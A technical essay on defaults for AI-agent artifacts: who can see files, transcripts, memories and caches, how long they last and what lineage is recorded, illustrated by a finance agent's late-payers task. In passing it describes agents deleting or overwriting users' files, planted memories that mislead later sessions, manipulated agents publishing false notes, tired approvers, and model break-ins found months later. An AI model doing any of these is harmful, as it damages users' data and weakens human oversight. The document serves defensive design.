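Unix systems already have most of what this requires. The right to delete a file depends on the permissions of its folder, so an agent that can create files in a folder can normally delete everyone else's files in it too. If a folder setting called the sticky bit is on, only the file's owner, the folder's owner or an administrator can delete or rename a file. If the agent also has its own account and a person owns the folder, the operating system will let the agent delete its own CSV file but not the employee's spreadsheets.

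An agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it, and writes accounted for 44% of the cases in the study, more than deletions. The employee's spreadsheets must therefore be read-only for the agent as well.

If the agent runs under the employee's account, the operating system lists the same owner for her files and the agent's. The harness could list every file the agent creates, store the list where the agent can't edit it, and refuse to delete any file that isn't on it. It should also record a fingerprint of each file's contents. If the employee has corrected the late-payers script by hand, the fingerprint will no longer match, and the harness can ask her before deleting the script.

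Somebody may still need a file that the agent created and nobody has changed since. For example, the nightly job stops working if the agent deletes the script, even though the agent wrote both. Moving files to a recoverable folder for a few weeks would give people time to notice such problems, but it is a poor choice for the billing export, which the company wants deleted.

### Tired approvers and broad access

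Staging, declassification and deletion all depend partly on a person's approval. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands may well approve the 51st without reading it. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

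Saltzer and Schroeder argued that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly and routinely, a principle they called psychological acceptability. They also recommended separation of privilege, under which an important action requires two keys held by different parties. Requiring a person to approve an agent's request resembles this arrangement, but it provides little protection if the person approves everything.

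Asking users for approval less often should help, as should asking about effects instead of commands. Users can learn almost nothing from a request to run "python3 setup.py", because the script could do anything. YoloFS instead prompts the user about the file that a command tries to open. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user actions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, at nearly the same success rate. With Flowsh, the first approval request concerned the attack itself in 39 of 45 attack runs. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions when they see this information.

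Another objection is that agents need broad access to be useful. In the Flowsh study, agents completed only 1.9% of Terminal-Bench runs in the strict sandbox, compared with 77.5% in the lax one. An administrator also cannot always list in advance what a task will require. The late-payers agent, for example, looked in the wrong table before it found the real due dates.

But needing to read widely is different from needing to keep the data afterwards. The agent may have had to search several tables, but the job never required saving 40,000 rows in a lasting file. Flowsh uses this difference by letting a command read most files but restricting what it can then change or send. This is how it completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs with only 0.4 approval requests per completed run. The lax sandbox needed 9.7 requests per completed run when it, too, had to get approval for every action without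 a safety guarantee.

Reading can still leak data, because whatever the agent reads may go into its transcript and to the model's provider. YoloFS therefore lets the agent work freely inside the project folder but, by default, asks the user before the agent opens files elsewhere in their home folder. The user can save each answer as a rule for that file or folder, so the agent's access grows with the task and the user isn't asked the same question again.

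## Defaults for agent-created artifacts

Saving a user's answer about a file or folder means the agent doesn't have to ask again, but agents create most artifacts without asking anyone. Suppose an employee gives an agent ten tasks a day and each task leaves 20 artifacts. Reviewing each artifact for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day, so nobody will do it. Default settings therefore determine who can open an artifact and how long it exists.

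Probably few people change these settings, and some learn about them too late. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. tsukuboshi (2026), a developer, discovered this only while looking for older conversations that were already gone. Willison (2025), a programmer who had 379 MB of transcripts, called the default "nasty" and explained how to raise the limit to 99,999 days. These are only two anecdotes, but both men write about software for other developers, and ordinary users presumably know their settings less well.

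### What current products do

OpenAI's Agents API, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service run agents for developers. Google's Memory Bank stores memories for agents, and Claude Code runs on the user's own computer. The table compares them using OpenAI's *Files and artifacts*, Amazon's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)*, Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* and Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's folders.

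| Product and artifact | Where it is | Who can see it | When it expires | Who can delete it | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents API, working files | Sandbox on OpenAI's servers | That session and the developer's application | Possibly after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | The developer, by deleting the session | 26 October 2026 |
| Agents API, published copies | OpenAI's storage, outside the sandbox | The developer's application | Not when the sandbox does | The developer | 27 October 2026 |
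| AgentCore, session files | Amazon's storage | That session | After 14 days without use, or when the developer updates the agent | The developer, by deleting the agent's runtime or endpoint | 19 April 2026 (preview) |
| AgentCore, long-term memory | A separate memory store | Later sessions of the agent | Never automatically | The developer | 28 June 2026 |
| Claude Code, transcripts | Plain text on the user's computer | Anyone who can read the user's files | After 30 days | The user | 16 October 2026 |
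| Claude Code, memory | The same | The same | Never automatically | The user | 16 October 2026 |
| Memory Bank, memories | Google's servers | Accounts with permission, separately for each user | Never, unless the developer sets a lifetime | The developer, by setting an expiry; the service, when it merges memories | 7 September 2026 |
| Foundry, session files | Microsoft's servers | The caller whose key matches the session | After up to 30 days | The caller | 15 June 2026 (preview) |

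OpenAI separates results from working files by folder. When the agent finishes a turn, OpenAI copies everything in an output folder to storage, where the developer's application can download it. Nobody can edit the copy, and its turn ID shows which step produced it, which is a simple form of lineage. But OpenAI chooses which files to copy by their location, without checking their content. If the late-payers agent saved the billing export in the output folder, the export would outlast the sandbox along with the report.

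In three of the five products, memories last longer than working files or transcripts unless somebody intervenes. Memories should expire first, because an old one can enter a prompt without anyone looking for it. In AgentCore, a memory can also outlast the conversation it came from. The service stores raw conversation events for 90 days by default, according to AWS's *class Memory (construct)*, and extracts long-term memories from them in the background. HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a republished AWS post, confirms that the service has no built-in way to delete these memories automatically. It suggests deleting summaries after 30 to 60 days and facts after six to 12 months, and considers keeping procedures indefinitely. Keeping procedures indefinitely is risky, because an outdated one can misdirect every session that follows it.

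Memory Bank lets developers set a lifetime for memories. In the simplest version of this setting, each update to a memory restarts its lifetime, so a planted memory could last indefinitely if later conversations kept updating it. Developers can avoid this by setting lifetimes only for new memories, because updates then leave the original expiry date unchanged. Microsoft's June 2026 update also lets developers set a lifetime when they create a memory store.

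Products that store similar data can have very different limits. Google Cloud keeps agent sessions for 365 days by default, while Oracle's *Delete Sessions* gives a default of 24 hours. Neither guide explains its figure, and a developer who moves an agent from one service to the other could easily miss the difference.

The protections on visibility also have gaps. AgentCore accepts commands that make a file private but doesn't enforce them within a session, because the agent is the only user of its virtual machine. Microsoft's Foundry can let the developer's application supply the key that separates users, without checking it, so a programming mistake could show one user's files to another. Its default is safer because it derives the key from the caller's sign-in.

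Delete commands can remove less than a user expects. Claude Code's purge command lists what it will remove from a project and asks for confirmation, but it leaves the scratchpad folder in place. Deleting a published copy at OpenAI leaves the original in the sandbox.

### Notes that expire with the task

A harness can avoid many stale memories by treating notes as temporary. Thea, a harness for robots described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), empties its task notes when the user gives a new instruction, then adds a short entry after each tool result. The notes record the robot's goal and progress, so the model doesn't have to work them out again in a long task.

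At the end of the task, a model reads the notes and proposes what to keep. General lessons, such as the user's preferred language, go into a memory file. Lessons about one tool go into a file for that tool, and a summary appears next to the tool's description in later tasks. The model scores each proposal, and the harness saves only those above a confidence threshold. Thea doesn't save the verdict on a single action directly, because only the rest of the task shows whether the robot recovered from a failure.

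A confidence threshold would not catch a false note if the model assigned it high confidence. For the late-payers agent, the threshold might well reject "The first query timed out" and accept a stranger's comment that invoices under €500 don't count as late. Letting notes expire leaves fewer memories to worry about, but the rest still need a recorded origin.

UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides, adds an order of preference for where to keep facts in coding projects. A fact that a test can enforce belongs in the code, where it takes up no space in the prompt. A fact that every session needs before acting belongs in AGENTS.md. The reasons for a lasting decision go into a history file that an agent searches when needed, and the status of unfinished work goes into a handoff note that is deleted with the task. Most other facts don't need saving.

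In an example from the slides, an agent working on a course's shared code spent 40 minutes on a bug involving Windows folder paths, then repeated the mistake in a new session two days later. A short warning in AGENTS.md prevents such repeats, and the slides recommend deleting it in the same change that removes the cause of the bug. The late-payers script could check that the due-date column still exists and stop if it doesn't, which would catch some changes that a saved note would miss.

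### A memory layer with rules of its own

In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) propose moving memory out of individual agents into middleware, a shared layer of software between agents and their storage. The layer would have hooks where an organisation can set rules on who may create, approve, edit, share, expire or delete a memory. Their program, altk-evolve, already works with Claude Code, Codex and two other agents.

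Each memory in altk-evolve has an owner, a type and a record of the task and session it came from. It is private until somebody publishes it. An agent can search for memories, save them and delete the ones it has permission to delete, but the tools for inspecting and merging memories are available only outside the agent. This division is sensible because an agent that has read a planted instruction can't use those tools to rearrange the whole store.

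However, the agent can publish a memory with one of its own tools, so privacy by default prevents accidental sharing but would not stop a manipulated agent from sharing a false note. An organisation would need to add an approval step to prevent that. Jayaram and colleagues want unapproved memories to have no influence while they wait for review, but list this as future work, along with rules for retention.

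Their evaluation shows what an agent would lose if the default were to save nothing. On AppWorld, a set of multi-step tasks, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 69.6% of tasks without the memory layer and 73.2% with it. The share of scenarios in which it completed every task rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, and from 19.1% to 47.6% for the hardest scenarios. These preliminary results come from one benchmark and measure the value of memory, not of the rules for managing it.

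### Proposed defaults

The next table gives a default for each of the six kinds of artifact. L marks a default that follows from least privilege, R marks one that follows from records management, and E marks one supported by the experiments described earlier. I marks an inference that none of these settles.

| Artifact | Who can see it | Lifetime | Lineage to record | Trust when read again | What promotes it |
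|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The user and the agent (L) | 30 days (I) | Session and sources (R) | That of the least trusted source (L) | The user saves or shares the file (R) |
| Transcripts and checkpoints | The user and a named investigator (L) | 30 days (I) | User, session and model (R) | Facts, but no orders (I) | Somebody uses it as evidence (R) |
| Memories and instruction files | The same user's sessions (L) | Task notes until the task ends; memories 90 days (I) | The origin of each statement (E) | Facts only, unless a person has approved the instruction (E) | A person approves the wording (I) |
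| Caches | People with the same access rights (E) | Until a source changes (E), and at most 24 hours (I) | Sources and their versions (E) | That of the source (L) | Nothing (I) |
| Derived datasets | People who may read every source (L) | 30 days (I), or less if a source must go sooner (R) | Query, date and sources (E) | That of the least trusted source (L) | The sources' owners approve (L) |
| Effects elsewhere | The audience the user chose (L) | A fixed end date for each job (I) | Address, account and session (R) | That of a stranger's text (I) | The user approves beforehand (L) |

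The 30-day limit is a compromise that gives a user time to resume work after a holiday and a manager time to mark a file as evidence. A company could just as reasonably choose 14 or 60 days. Giving every artifact an expiry date matters more than the exact limit, because people rarely go back to delete things they don't know about. For checkpoints, one complete copy of the conversation is enough, since repeated copies add nothing to what someone can reconstruct.

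The 90-day limit for memories depends on the agent being able to recheck facts easily, as it can with the due dates. Instruction files that a person has approved can last longer, but somebody should review them when the code or policy changes. Agents should write each memory from only a few messages, so that forgetting one message later doesn't erase many unrelated memories.

A user needs to approve a private memory only when it gains influence, either because other people's agents will read it or because it moves into an instruction file. One reason to protect instruction files is that, in the experiments on spreading messages, the messages passed between agents far more readily from instruction files than from other files.

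A one-day limit on how long cache entries are kept is realistic. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google caches data for its published Gemini models by default, separates the caches by project and deletes entries within 24 hours. On some models, Google may write part of this data to disk, but an administrator can turn that off. Search indexes are an exception, because rebuilding them every day would be wasteful. An index entry should instead be deleted along with its source document.

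Promotion also changes an artifact's lifetime. When the user moves a report from the staging area to a shared folder, the retention period for that class of record replaces the 30-day limit.

### The late-payers task under these defaults

Suppose the finance employee orders the late-payers report on 2 March 2026. The harness opens a private staging folder and gives the agent temporary permission to read the billing columns. The agent still exports 40,000 rows, because defaults can't make it choose a better query. But only the employee and the agent can open the file, and the harness records the query, the time and the source.

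When the agent finds the real due dates, it records the finding in its task notes. At the end of the task, it saves a memory that names the table, the session and the date of the check. Only the employee's own sessions can read this memory, but the accountant who maintains the table can approve it for use by the finance team's other agents.

The agent can't start the nightly job unless the employee explicitly agrees, so it asks her whether to refresh the figures every night until 30 June. She says yes. The harness saves the script with the job, because the job depends on it, and lets the job read only the columns it needs.

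She then reads the report and moves it to the finance department's folder, where it becomes a finance report with a link to the script and the query. The export stays in the staging folder, where the job overwrites it each night. If the script saved dated files instead, the 30-day limit would leave about 30 of them, or 1.2 million rows. Without a limit, there would be 14.6 million rows after a year.

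On 1 April, the harness deletes the transcript and other scratch files and logs what it deleted and under which rule. The model's provider deletes its own copy on a separate schedule (30 days under Anthropic's standard terms for business customers). The memory expires on 31 May, so the next session after that has to check the table again.

The job stops on 30 June, and the last export disappears 30 days later. The report remains until the end of 2032 under the six-year rule for finance reports. The harness can then use the recorded lineage to find the script and any index entries that nobody else needs.

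If a manager withdraws a customer's credit because of the report, a person still has to save that customer's figures with the decision.

### Evidence lost to short lifetimes

A 30-day limit can destroy evidence that nobody yet knows is important. Anthropic found one of the four break-ins by its models in August, seven months after it happened, because it still had the transcript. The proposed default would have deleted that transcript in February.

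One option is to keep a log of the agent's actions, without the data they handled, for longer than the full transcript. Such a log would have helped Anthropic find the break-in, but the company's later re-runs of the PyPI incident needed the full transcript. Keeping full transcripts longer is therefore justified for security tests and other high-risk work, where investigators may need them. A legal hold should also suspend deletion automatically.

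AWS recommends a similar separation for ordinary business use. Its *AGENTCOST03-BP03 Implement cost-optimized state persistence and lifecycle management* advises customers who must keep session data longer than AgentCore's 14 days to export it to separate storage with its own retention rules. Customers have to set up the export before the data expires.

The ability to resume work is easier to protect. A harness can warn the user a few days before it deletes an unfinished session and offer to postpone the deletion. AgentCore's rule about updates is harder to plan around, because a new version of the agent resets a session's files even if somebody used them the day before. A developer who releases an update could therefore delete a user's unfinished work without knowing it existed.

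Willison's preference for keeping everything is reasonable on his own computer, where he bears most of the risk. But those transcripts can contain passwords and other people's data, so a very long retention limit is a poor default for users who haven't thought about it.

### Knowledge that a team needs

Strict privacy can also make agents repeat one another's mistakes. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a coding agent learns from a failure not to copy one service's test settings to the live system. If the lesson stays in memory private to one developer, every colleague's agent can make the same mistake, and the lesson is lost when that developer switches tools.

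According to the UT Austin slides, personal preferences may stay private, but facts about a project should be in the shared repository. An agent can follow both rules by proposing a lesson about the project as an ordinary change to AGENTS.md, which colleagues review like code. They can then read the lesson without access to the transcript it came from.

Some work requires agents to share files as well as lessons. AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* describes both session-isolated storage and a customer's own file system that several sessions and agents can use. Session-isolated storage is the better default because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people complain when they lack access but not when they have too much.

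When lessons are private by default, some useful ones will still never reach the team because nobody takes the time to share them. A weekly list of suggested lessons for the team to approve could reduce that loss, if the list is short enough for people to read.

### Lineage that reveals too much

A record of where an artifact came from can disclose confidential information even after the source is gone. If the record for a staffing plan lists a file called "redundancies_draft" and a message from an employment lawyer, anyone who reads it can guess that the company is planning redundancies.

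The harness should therefore replace file names with random identifiers and limit access to people who may see every source. Fingerprints computed from the content are less suitable for short secrets. For example, Alice's five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values, so a computer could fingerprint them all almost instantly and find the match.

Deleting the lineage together with the source would protect more information but would make the remaining copies hard to find, so the lineage has to last as long as anything derived from the source. After that, the harness can reduce it to an entry in the deletion log. Google makes a similar choice with Memory Bank's edit history, keeping earlier versions of memories for 365 days by default. This helps to trace a false memory but also preserves wording that somebody may have corrected for good reason.

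Lineage records therefore need their own protection, and a company that can't provide it may be better off creating fewer derived files. This objection is weakest for large exports, because a record of the query is far less sensitive than 40,000 billing rows that nobody can trace.

### Homes, companies and public bodies

A home user has no administrator to correct a bad setting and usually no duty to keep records, so the defaults should be simple. The harness should keep files private, warn the user before it deletes a transcript, and provide one command that removes everything from a project, including the scratch folder. The user can reasonably keep transcripts for years, but the software should first offer to remove any passwords it finds.

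Companies need retention rules that employees can't easily override. A retention period like Willison's 274 years would be hard to defend to a customer who asked for her data back. In Claude Code, the organisation's settings override the user's. These settings can also apply the usual age limit to transcripts from the desktop app, which Claude Code otherwise keeps regardless of age. A company should decide how long to keep each type of record, name someone who can impose a legal hold, and keep customer data out of transcripts where possible.

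Public bodies may have to keep more, because citizens and courts can ask how an official reached a decision. A US agency, for example, can't simply let a transcript expire if it has become a federal record. When an official uses an agent's work in a decision, the harness should copy the relevant prompts and results into the agency's system before the provider deletes them. The remaining scratch files can follow the 30-day default if an approved schedule allows it. An agency without an approved schedule should keep possible records until it has one, even though this leaves more sensitive material to protect.
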